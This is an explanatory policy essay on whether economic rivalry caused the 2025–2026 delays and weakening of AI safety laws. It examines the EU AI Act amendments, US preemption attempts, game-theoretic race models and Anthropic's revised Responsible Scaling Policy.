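# Is economic rivalry the main threat to AI safety law? The attempts of 2025 and 2026 to delay, weaken or override AI rules

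## What counts as weakening an AI law, and what could cause it?

Laws that deal specifically with artificial intelligence (AI) are only a few years old. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and the European Commission describes it in *AI Act* as the world's first comprehensive legal framework for AI. The US Congress has passed nothing comparable, and most American AI law comes from the states. The Platte Institute, a Nebraska think tank, counts 38 states with such laws in *Changes in AI Regulations*. In 2025 and 2026, EU legislators postponed a large part of the AI Act before it applied, and the US federal government tried several times to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws.

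People who want AI safety laws to last have two different worries. One is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches skilled humans at most intellectual work. Some advocates of regulation argued that AGI was only a few years off. If it doesn't arrive in that time, voters and legislators may decide that the danger was imaginary and drop the laws. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, fears a "boy-who-cried wolf situation" in which nobody is listening by the time real AGI arrives.

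The other worry is economic rivalry, which does not depend on any forecast about AGI. A government that thinks its companies are falling behind foreign ones has a motive to cut rules that slow its companies down or cost them money, whether AGI comes next year, in thirty years or never. Advocates can protect the laws against failed forecasts by being more careful about dates, but that care will not help much if rivalry is the main danger.

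### Five forms of rollback

Rollback means any act that leaves an AI law weaker than it was at enactment. It can take five forms:

- Repeal: in January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, as the law firm Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on “Ensuring a National Policy Framework* (2025) recounts.
- Delay: with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators moved the start of the rules for AI in areas such as hiring and credit from August 2026 to December 2027.
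- Narrowing: the same legislators replaced a duty on firms to ensure that their staff understand AI with a duty to take measures that support such understanding.
- Override by a higher authority: the US House passed a ten-year moratorium on the enforcement of state AI laws in 2025. This one failed, since the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025).
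- Non-enforcement: EU countries had until August 2025 to name the authorities that police the AI Act, and delays in doing so left parts of the Act without anyone to apply them.

Some ways of weakening a law are easier than others. A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order with a signature, while repealing a statute requires the legislature to act. A law may also go unenforced without anyone deciding that it should.

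Delay looks like the mildest of the five, but it can have permanent effects. Under Article 111(2) of the AI Act, a high-risk system whose type and model is already on the market when the rules start to apply stays outside them until its maker significantly changes the design. Sixteen extra months therefore mean sixteen more months in which firms can launch products that may never have to comply. (Systems for public authorities are an exception. They must comply by August 2030 in any event, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains.)

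A rollback may or may not be a mistake. In the 2026 regulation, EU legislators also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", so that AI that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer makes a product high-risk. They called this a clarification, but it counts as narrowing the law because it takes some systems out of the strictest rules, though it may also be sensible.

A law's durability is how far it keeps its scope, obligations and enforcement after enactment. Some parts of a law can last better than others. The EU regulation that introduced the delay also banned AI tools that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and gave the Commission's AI Office powers of inspection. Legal 500 therefore considers the usual description of the regulation as a postponement incomplete.

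### AI safety law in the narrow sense

Most AI laws have little to do with catastrophe. AI safety law in the narrow sense regulates the developers of the most capable models to prevent severe harm. The closest provision in the AI Act is Article 55, which requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. An American example is the FRONTIER Act, still only a bill, which covers risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting by AI developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Rules against discriminatory hiring software or deepfake pornography, or on the safety of AI in lifts and medical devices, belong to other kinds of law, and the case for them does not depend on predictions of AGI.

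Some of these may face more pressure than others. In 2026 the EU delayed its high-risk rules, kept the start date for its rules on general-purpose models, and extended its bans to cover abusive deepfakes. In the United States, Trump's executive order of December 2025 called for a federal law to override state AI laws but exempted child safety protections, as Mondaq's *Executive Order on AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations* notes. So what happens to a hiring rule is weak evidence of what will happen to a rule on frontier models, unless there is reason to think the same cause would affect both.

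### How the EU AI Act is built

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It now bans nine practices, including social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. A firm that breaks one of these bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. High-risk systems come next. A system can be classed as high-risk because it is used in a sensitive area listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit, education, policing or migration. It can also be classed as high-risk because it is a product, or the safety component of a product, covered by the EU product legislation listed in Annex I, which includes rules on toys, lifts and medical devices. Most other systems are subject to light transparency duties or none. General-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and underlie chatbots, are covered in a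 separate chapter. Their providers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

These duties start in stages. The first bans applied from February 2025, the rules on general-purpose models from August 2025, and the rest was to follow by August 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now puts the last main milestone at August 2028, because legislators moved the product-linked rules back by a year as well. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) records the same change. Staging gave European standards bodies time to write harmonised standards, which firms need to turn the broad high-risk requirements into something an engineer can check. Authorities presume that a firm which follows these standards complies with the law. But staging also meant that the most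 demanding duties would not apply for years, which left them open to delay, because postponing a duty that no firm has yet had to meet carries little political risk.

### How US federal and state law relate

In the United States, Congress and the state legislatures can regulate the same subject, but under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause federal law prevails over conflicting state law. The displacement of state law by federal law is called preemption. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) explains that Congress can preempt state law expressly in a statute. If the statute does not say so, courts can still infer preemption, either because federal regulation is so pervasive that it leaves states no room ("field" preemption) or because a state law conflicts with federal law. A conflict exists when a firm cannot obey both laws, or when the state law is an obstacle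 to what Congress set out to achieve. In every case, courts look for the purpose of Congress. They have sometimes, though not consistently, presumed that Congress does not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over matters such as health and safety unless it makes that clear.

A president cannot preempt state law alone, because preemption has to come from a statute or from an agency rule that Congress has clearly authorised. The law firm Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) describes Trump's December order as a set of instructions to federal agencies that may lead to lawsuits and funding conditions but leaves every state AI law in force. Broadband Breakfast reported that, as of late November 2026, no federal attempt to override state AI laws had become a statute.

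How much a federal statute that preempts state AI laws would weaken regulation depends on its design. A ceiling sets the most that any state may demand and overrides stricter state laws. A floor sets a minimum, overriding weaker state laws but allowing stricter ones. A pure floor would hardly count as rollback. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, proposed floor preemption for her bill in November 2026. A moratorium bars states from passing or enforcing AI laws for a set period, and Congress need not put anything in their place.

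### The candidate causes

Economic rivalry is the most visible possible cause. The competitiveness argument is that governments should weaken a rule because it makes domestic firms, or the whole country, lose ground to rivals. Trump opened the White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025), the December order, by linking American leadership in AI to "national and economic security and dominance". His adviser Sriram Krishnan said in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) that the aim of the race is for most of the world to use American chips, models and applications. A country can win or lose that contest for market share without anybody building AGI.

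Krishnan has also made the failed-forecast argument. *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* quotes and attacks a post in which he called the idea of imminent AGI harmful and "now effectively proven wrong". In August 2025, David Sacks, another White House adviser on AI, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" (Fortune, 2025), using a dismissive word for people who expect catastrophe from AI. OpenAI had just released GPT-5, and many people found it disappointing. Yet according to Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences*, the model fell exactly on the exponential trend in METR's time-horizon measurements, which track how long a task AI systems can complete. A forecast can therefore lose credibility before anyone has shown it to be false, and that loss may be enough to endanger a law.

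Another possible cause is that governments were not ready. In the recitals of the 2026 regulation (the numbered explanations before its articles), the European Union blamed the postponement on late standards and on national authorities that did not yet exist. Such problems could delay any complicated law, even in a country with no rivals.

Industry lobbying is a separate cause from economic rivalry, because firms that must bear the cost of a rule have reason to resist it regardless of where their competitors are based. The Platte Institute reports that major technology companies with a long record of opposing extensive AI regulation supported Trump's order. Their support does not show that their lobbying led to the order.

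A final possible cause is the objection to differing state rules, usually called a "patchwork". The White House complained of an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" in *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the fact sheet that accompanied the order. American businesses made this kind of complaint long before the present race. The Congressional Research Service cites a 1999 brief in which the US Chamber of Commerce told the Supreme Court, in a car safety case, that judge-made state law was a poor way to set nationwide standards.

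The causes can reinforce one another, and the link between AGI forecasts and rivalry makes them especially hard to rank. Marcus argues that loud predictions of imminent AGI helped persuade the White House that large language models were critical to the nation's survival. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes the related charge that administrations of both parties used investment, executive power and "regulatory inaction" to push American firms ahead in a race to AGI. If this is right, a confident forecast can weaken a law long before the predicted date by making the race seem more urgent. Rivalry over markets would remain without the forecasts, but it might be much less intense.

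### Telling the causes apart

The recitals of the 2026 regulation, which give its official reasons, justify the delay by unreadiness. None of the 47 recitals mentions AGI. Recital 21 uses the word "competitiveness", but to support a request for more technical standards. On its face, this counts against both AGI forecasts and economic rivalry as causes of the delay.

But the stated reason may not be the real one, because officials choose reasons they can defend in public and in court. One check is to ask what they would have done if the stated reason were their only one. Late standards justify a later start, ideally one tied to when the standards arrive, as the European Commission first proposed before legislators settled on fixed dates. They do not explain a softer duty on staff training. Similarly, someone who objected only to the patchwork of fifty different rulebooks could accept a single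 strict one. Trump's order calls for a national framework that is "minimally burdensome", so it must have a further motive, whether rivalry, lobbying or a general dislike of regulation.

Knowing who pressed for a change also helps identify its cause. An American company that lobbies Brussels for lighter rules is unlikely to be doing so out of concern for Europe's competitiveness. The motives of domestic firms are harder to judge, because a company that only wants lower costs will talk about China to officials who already worry about it.

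Timing is more useful, because a rule cannot be weakened in reaction to something that has not happened yet. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was still talking of AGI as imminent in January 2025. In August, Goldman (2025) described the retreat from such talk in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*. By then Trump had already revoked Biden's order, and the House had already passed its moratorium. The December order came afterwards, so going by its date alone, it could have been a reaction to that retreat. The failed-forecast worry cannot be fully tested yet, because the forecasts that Marcus was disputing in mid-2025 gave AGI until 2027 or 2028 to arrive.

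The last kind of evidence comes from laws that were never justified by the prospect of AGI. The EU's high-risk rules address bias, unreliable behaviour, weak security and opacity, which are all faults of systems already in use. Disappointment about AGI gives nobody much reason to cut these rules, but rivalry, lobbying and unreadiness all could. If failed AGI forecasts were causing the weakening, the rules on the most capable models should be weakened first and the rules on hiring software should survive. The EU's 2026 delay instead postponed the high-risk rules, which cover hiring software, and not the rules on the most capable models. But the high-risk rules were also the ones still waiting for their standards, so the delay fits unreadiness at least as well as rivalry.

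## How does economic rivalry put pressure on a law, and does the pressure depend on when AGI arrives?

Rivalry between countries changes a law only when somebody acts on it, such as a company that makes a threat or a minister who worries about investment. Some of this pressure would exist even if nobody expected AGI, but some depends heavily on the belief that AGI is near. A simple game with invented numbers can show how much that belief matters.

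### How rivalry reaches legislators

A company can put pressure on a law by threatening to leave. In May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, Reuters reported that OpenAI might pull out of Europe "if regulations bite". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, cites that report and argues that companies and governments use the AI race to justify dismantling oversight. The force of such a threat depends on what the law applies to. If a rule covers only models developed inside the country, a firm can move its laboratory abroad and keep its customers. Most of the AI Act instead covers what firms sell in the EU, wherever they developed it. To avoid those rules, a firm has to withhold the product and give up the revenue. That makes the threat more expensive to carry out, but legislators still can't easily tell whether a firm is bluffing.

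Governments also fear losing investment that no company has threatened to withdraw. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced $650 billion of AI spending for a single year, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. The hope of attracting even a small part of that gives a minister a reason to soften a rule before any company asks, and this influence is hard for researchers to document because there was no request.

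A foreign government can penalize a country for keeping a law. Abiri writes that President Trump dismissed AI safeguards as threats to "American technological leadership" and pressed allies to deregulate too. A tariff or a limit on access to chips would hurt a country that kept its rule, even if the rule cost its own firms nothing. *Is Geopolitics Reversing the Brussels Effect*, from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, suggests that dependence on foreign technology has made the EU vulnerable to this kind of pressure. A trading partner that wants to protect its companies' sales can apply it even if it has no view on AGI.

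Some companies also invoke rivalry in public to advance their own interests. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the habit back to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make America "fall behind Chinese competitors". In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website against SB 1047, a Californian bill on safety testing, arguing that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's 2025 submission on Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and connected it to every proposal the company made, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also cites OpenAI's use of the race to argue against copyright rules.

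A company that gives the same reason for every item on its list probably chose the items before the reason. A self-interested argument can still be correct, and Transformer accepts that some people who make this one believe it. Transformer is not neutral either, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, concentrates on global catastrophic risks.

The last channel is fear of a rival's military lead. Some of this fear concerns ordinary weapons and intelligence work. According to Transformer, the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. A more extreme version concerns AGI. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that racing to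 build AGI first risks a race to the bottom on both safety practices and the rules that govern them.

Military fear can lead governments to tighten AI rules. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* separates military victory from economic victory, which it compares to securing oil. A government that expects a war fought with AI weapons has good reason to impose strict controls on its most capable systems so that rivals cannot steal or buy them, whereas one that wants market share would rather sell as widely as possible. American politicians and executives often treat the two aims as one. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls this fusion a "critical asset" for American AI firms because it brings them government patronage.

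### A two-country game

These invented numbers illustrate the incentive. Two countries each earn 10 from their AI sectors, and each can keep or relax its safety rule. A country that keeps its rule gets a safety benefit, s, because the rule prevents accidents and abuses. If only one country relaxes its rule, its firms take business worth t from the other country. Let s be 3 and t be 4.

| | Country B keeps its rule | Country B relaxes its rule |
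|---|---|---|
| Country A keeps its rule | A 13, B 13 | A 9, B 14 |
| Country A relaxes its rule | A 14, B 9 | A 10, B 10 |

If country B keeps its rule, country A gets 13 by keeping its own and 14 by relaxing it. If B relaxes its rule, A gets 9 by keeping its own and 10 by relaxing it. A therefore does better by relaxing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both relax and get 10, although both could have had 13 by keeping their rules. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise by both countries to keep their rules would not solve it, because each would gain 1 by breaking the promise.

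If t is now 2, a country that relaxes its rule alone gets 12, less than the 13 it would get by keeping it. A country that keeps its rule alone gets 11, more than the 10 it would get by relaxing too. Both therefore keep the rule. Rivalry leads a country to relax only when t is greater than s, that is, when the business at stake is worth more to it than the safety it gives up.

The channels described above all affect these two quantities or officials' estimates of them. A threat to relocate raises t if officials believe it. A trading partner's tariff has the same effect as a higher t because it adds to the cost of keeping the rule. Industry campaigns can work without changing either quantity, by persuading officials that t is high or s is low.

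### Adding the chance that AGI is near

AGI affects the game through lawmakers' beliefs. Let p be the probability they assign to AGI being near. If it is near, being ahead is worth g more, and a safety rule prevents h more harm. The business at stake becomes t = 4 + pg, and the safety benefit becomes s = 3 + ph. A country relaxes its rule when 4 + pg > 3 + ph, or equivalently when 1 + p(g − h) > 0.

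If p is zero, g and h drop out, leaving the original game, which favours relaxing by a margin of 1. The effect of raising p depends on whether g or h is larger. The table gives t minus s, so a positive number means both countries relax.

| Belief that AGI is near (p) | g = 10, h = 20 | g = 20, h = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.3 | −2 | 4 |

Expecting AGI protects the law when the extra harm outweighs the extra prize, and the pressure disappears once p is above 0.1. When the prize outweighs the harm, the same expectation increases the pressure and can lead countries to abandon a rule they would keep under ordinary commercial rivalry. For example, if t starts at 2 instead of 4, both countries keep the rule at p = 0, but with g = 20 and h = 10 they abandon it once p passes 0.1.

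The two worries about AI safety laws are connected. Suppose AGI doesn't arrive on schedule and legislators lower p from 0.3 to 0.05. With g = 10 and h = 20, they now relax a rule they had been keeping. The failed forecast reduced the fear that protected the law, but without rivalry they would have had no reason to relax it. With g = 20 and h = 10, the same drop in p reduces the pressure from 4 to 1.5, which is still enough for them to relax the rule.

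Which case is more realistic depends on what people expect AGI to do. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups, each implying different values in the game. Believers in "dominance" think the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, will control it and gain overwhelming power over the rest, so for them g is enormous. Believers in "extinction" expect much the same pace of progress but think humanity will lose control, so for them h is enormous and winning is worth little. Those who expect "replacement" think AI will take over many human tasks without overturning the economy or the military balance. For them g and h are both modest, and a change in p matters much less.

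A large g also requires something like a finish line. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that only a "hard takeoff" would provide one. In that scenario, an AI system that crosses some threshold improves itself without limit, so whoever gets there second has lost. The post adds that almost everyone who believes in such a takeoff expects it to end in disaster, because nobody would have time to correct the system. If so, anyone who accepts a very large g should also accept a very large h, which mostly defeats the case for racing. The dominance group disagrees about whether people could control such a system. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a different reason to doubt the finish line: Chinese laboratories would probably follow closely behind an American superintelligence, so the United States might not hold a monopoly for long.

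There is some evidence for the p = 0 case. The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, who rejects the idea of imminent AGI, belonged to an administration that tried to remove state AI laws in the name of the race. His colleague David Sacks described victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". For these officials, a low p did not end the pressure. By contrast, senior officials under President Biden became increasingly concerned about AGI after the release of ChatGPT, and Biden issued the AI order that Trump later revoked. That looks like the case in which fear protects rules. But the two administrations differed in many other ways, and Transformer reports that the Trump administration is divided over whether AGI is imminent. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which sounds closer to a belief in a decisive prize.

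Rivalry can therefore threaten a law even when nobody expects AGI, and in that sense the threat is "independent of timelines". But its strength depends on what people expect, and not every law faces it. The date AGI actually arrives does not appear in the game, because legislators act on what they believe beforehand. Rules on the most capable models get more of their benefit from h than a rule on hiring software does, so a fall in p weakens the case for keeping them more.

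### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

The best-known formal model of an AI race assumes that the race has a finish line. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models n teams competing to build the first true AI, which is assumed to be extremely powerful. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Here s is a level of caution, unlike the safety benefit in the game above. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

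A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. Here e stands for enmity, or how much the teams dislike one another. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all choose the same safety level s. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If μ is at least en, teams take full precautions.

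The three researchers also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues proved that, in this model, adding competitors always makes disaster more likely when teams know nothing about any team's capability or know every team's capability. The effect can reverse when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams compete.

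In the model, the risk is lowest when teams don't know the scores, and at full enmity complete knowledge is at least as dangerous as partial knowledge. When every team can see the scores, the leader sets its safety at its lead over the runner-up divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a close contest is dangerous. This matters now because AI developers publish test results and release products that rivals can examine. Abiri cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Those percentages don't correspond to units in the model, but the model implies that a narrowing gap encourages the leader to cut corners on safety.

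Unlike the two-country game, the model includes a disaster that gives every team zero, whoever caused it, and teams still cut precautions. The model cannot show that rivalry endangers laws whatever the timeline, though, because transformative AI is one of its assumptions, which amounts to setting p at 1 in the two-country game. Its players are also developers, who choose their own precautions. A law that binds every developer in a country takes that choice away and leaves governments as the players. Having fewer competitors usually helps, though two governments may feel more enmity towards each other than two laboratories in the same city.

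### Weak points of the two-country game

The game treats a country as one person with one set of interests, but real governments hear much more from some people than from others. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a report from a Brussels research centre that had support from Amazon and Microsoft, notes that when a few firms hold most of the power in an industry, the state can watch them more easily but is also more open to capture. If officials count the firms' gain in full but the public's safety at half its value, they treat s as 1.5 instead of 3 and will relax the rule even when t is only 2. From outside, this would look like a response to foreign competition.

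Divided government can also help a law. CERRE describes an unresolved tension between the federal government, which has moved towards steering AI development to beat China, and states such as California and New York, which have passed AI laws closer to the Biden approach. A governor may give the race with China much less weight than a president does, so no single value of t describes the United States.

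Another weakness of the game is its assumption that a rule benefits only the country that has it. Many harms from AI cross borders, and a model released in one country can help criminals in another. Suppose that half of the benefit of each country's rule goes to the other country. If both keep their rules, they still get 13 each, because each receives 1.5 from its own rule and 1.5 from its neighbour's. But a country that relaxes its rule loses only the 1.5 it received from that rule. With t = 2, a country that relaxes alone gets 13.5, so both countries relax a rule that they would have kept in the original game.

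Shared harm also changes the AGI calculation. In the case where fear protected the law, with g = 10 and h = 20, a country relaxed its law only while p was below 0.1. If half the safety benefit goes abroad, the part that stays at home is 1.5 + 10p, while the business at stake is 4 + 10p, which is larger by 2.5 at every value of p. Even if legislators were certain that AGI was near, and more afraid of it than eager for it, each country would still do better by relaxing its law, unless the two could reach an agreement that both could enforce.

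For some dangers, one reckless laboratory is enough to cause a catastrophe, so a country's own rule is useless while its rival has none. Suppose the benefit of 3 arrives only when both countries keep the rule, and t = 2. Each country then gets 13 if both keep it. A country that relaxes alone gets 12, so neither wants to relax first. But a country that keeps its rule alone gets 8, which is worse than the 10 it would get if both relaxed. Both countries keeping the rule and both relaxing it are therefore stable outcomes, and which one they reach depends on what each believes about the other. In this version of the game, reliable information about a rival's rules could save a law, while false information could lead a country to abandon it.

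A large market reduces the pressure on a strict law. Foreign companies want to sell to Europeans, so they follow EU rules, and they often find it cheaper to make one version of a product for the whole world. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called the EU's resulting ability to set standards far outside Europe the "Brussels effect". In the game, this effect reduces t. Suppose half of the business that lax firms could take from a strict country is in that country's own market, and they have to obey its rule to sell there. Then t falls from 4 to 2 and the rule survives.

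The Brussels effect has limits. It doesn't stop lax firms from gaining in other markets, and it offers no protection against a rival's army. It also works only if companies value the market more than they dislike the rule. The Takshashila Institution argues that geopolitics may have reversed the effect. In its account, the EU used to rely on the size of its market, but it now depends on technology that others control and has turned to promoting AI adoption. The commentary is short and doesn't test the claim, and a delay in the EU's rules could have other causes. Still, the logic is sound, because a threat to withhold a product is more frightening when there is no domestic substitute.

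### Is China in the race?

In the game so far, the rival is competing for the same prize. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, disputes this in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He argues that the idea of a US–China race to a decisive and lasting advantage is largely a Western story. It rests on several assumptions, including that AI can speed up AI research and that a leader can keep its lead indefinitely. Amadori and colleagues quote him as granting that AI might one day reach such a point. But he objects to treating the race as a fact when China does not appear to be racing, because believing in the race can lead both countries to start one.

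Much of the evidence concerns what the Chinese government funds. Transformer points out that the AI+ Initiative, China's main AI plan, concentrates on spreading AI through industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The latest five-year plan refers to exploring "development paths for general artificial intelligence", but the Chinese term can also mean AI with many uses. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) likewise contrasts Beijing's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. The Transformer article is not independent support, since its author co-wrote the research behind it with Ó hÉigeartaigh.

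ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the dispute as a debate between a believer and a sceptic, using evidence up to early 2025. The believer could cite Chinese founders who say they want AGI, and a Bank of China programme worth 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years. The sceptic replied that the money was spread across robotics, biomanufacturing and other fields. A ministry's "AGI" projects planned data centres with 1,024 advanced chips each, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. The believer blamed US export controls for the difference. The sceptic answered that China had added an estimated one million AI chips in 2024 but had scattered them over small, often underused sites. ChinaTalk judged the sceptic's case stronger, particularly on government policy, but warned that this could change.

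There are serious counterarguments. In October 2025, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) contributed to an NBC News article on Alibaba's public embrace of AGI and superintelligence. CSET's summary of the article (2025) presents Alibaba's position as a challenge to the common view that China cares only about practical applications. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) treats the race as plain fact, writing that AI development has produced two "barely controlled" races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. Brookings takes a middle position, that Chinese developers do compete hard, but mostly on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines.

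The Brookings reply matters most for the durability of AI laws. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, American politicians have overestimated g, the prize for reaching AGI before China. But he has not shown that t is small when p is zero. Chinese firms sell cheap models and robots whether or not they believe in superintelligence, and a government that wants its own firms to win those customers still has a motive to cut rules.

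His argument weakens the common claim that America must deregulate because China has no rules. China made Baidu wait months for a licence before it could offer its ERNIE chatbot to the general public in 2023. Whether China has rules makes no difference in the original game, where a country gains by relaxing whatever its rival does, but it matters a great deal in the version where a rule works only if both countries keep one. In that version, an American legislator who wrongly thinks that China has no safety rules would relax America's for no good reason, and China might then respond. Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, but they worry that American policy could provoke it to begin.

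### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has given an unusually open account of how rivalry weakened one of its safety rules. The rule was a voluntary promise, so the case is only indirect evidence of how rivalry affects a legislature. In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

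On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the previous version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) with version 3.0. Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The policy has an appendix entitled "Commitments Related to Competitors", which Anthropic kept in the July 2026 edition.

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic's main justification for easing its safety restrictions was a collective action problem. The risk of catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do. If Anthropic slowed down to put safeguards in place and others didn't, it would fall behind, and less responsible companies could take the lead. An Anthropic executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark also quoted in Semafor's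 *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

This resembles the version of the game where one careless player spoils the result for everyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. His p was high and he took the dangers seriously, but the company concluded that pausing alone would prevent little harm. So a belief in imminent AGI did not protect the commitment, and it may have made falling behind look worse. Anthropic's explanation also suits its commercial interests, and it's impossible to tell from the company's own account how much each motive counted.

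It is also unclear how much the company gave up. Readers discussing *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong disagreed about whether such pause commitments had ever meant that a developer would stop while its rivals carried on. One thought it would be strange to read the earlier language as having an unwritten exception for when competitors did not pause.

Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down unless regulators stepped in. A law would remove part of this difficulty because it would bind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at the same time, and none of them could gain on the others by ignoring it. It would not bind developers in China unless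 they sold their models in the country that passed it.

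## What did the EU change in its AI Act, and was competitiveness the reason?

The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act had more than one cause. Late standards and missing national authorities account for most of the delay to the high-risk rules, but not for the lighter duties that came with it. The EU's drive for competitiveness explains those better. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, four months after ruling one out.

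### From the Draghi report to the proposal

The Commission drafts EU laws, which the European Parliament and the Council of member state governments then amend and adopt. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on European competitiveness that the Commission had requested. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for members of the Parliament, cites Draghi's warning that too much regulation can hold EU companies back "compared to other blocs". Draghi also argued that accumulated rules raise costs and keep new firms out of markets.

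On 11 February 2025 the Commission published *A simpler and faster Europe*, a plan to cut regulatory burdens. Its work programme, published the same day, announced the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive, which it had proposed in 2022. The directive would have helped people harmed by AI to win compensation, for instance by letting courts presume in some cases that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission's official reason was that it saw no prospect of agreement. Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, told the Financial Times that the aim was to make Europe more competitive by cutting red tape, and denied that American pressure was the reason. The directive had never become law, so withdrawing it was not strictly a rollback, but it is an early case of a senior official openly giving competitiveness as the reason for dropping an AI rule.

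Vice President JD Vance gave his Paris speech against excessive regulation on the same day. The Commission must have prepared its work programme before he spoke, so the speech can't have caused the withdrawal.

Bloomberg reported in April 2025 that the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission to object to the draft code of practice for general-purpose AI models, a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's rules on those models. In August President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and regulations he thought unfair to American technology companies. In the 2026 amendments, legislators left the duties on general-purpose models in place and postponed rules that also bind European banks, employers and manufacturers. If American pressure had shaped those amendments, general-purpose models should have got the most relief, since American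 companies make most of the leading ones. The pressure may have made EU policymakers keener to deregulate in general, but that is much harder to test.

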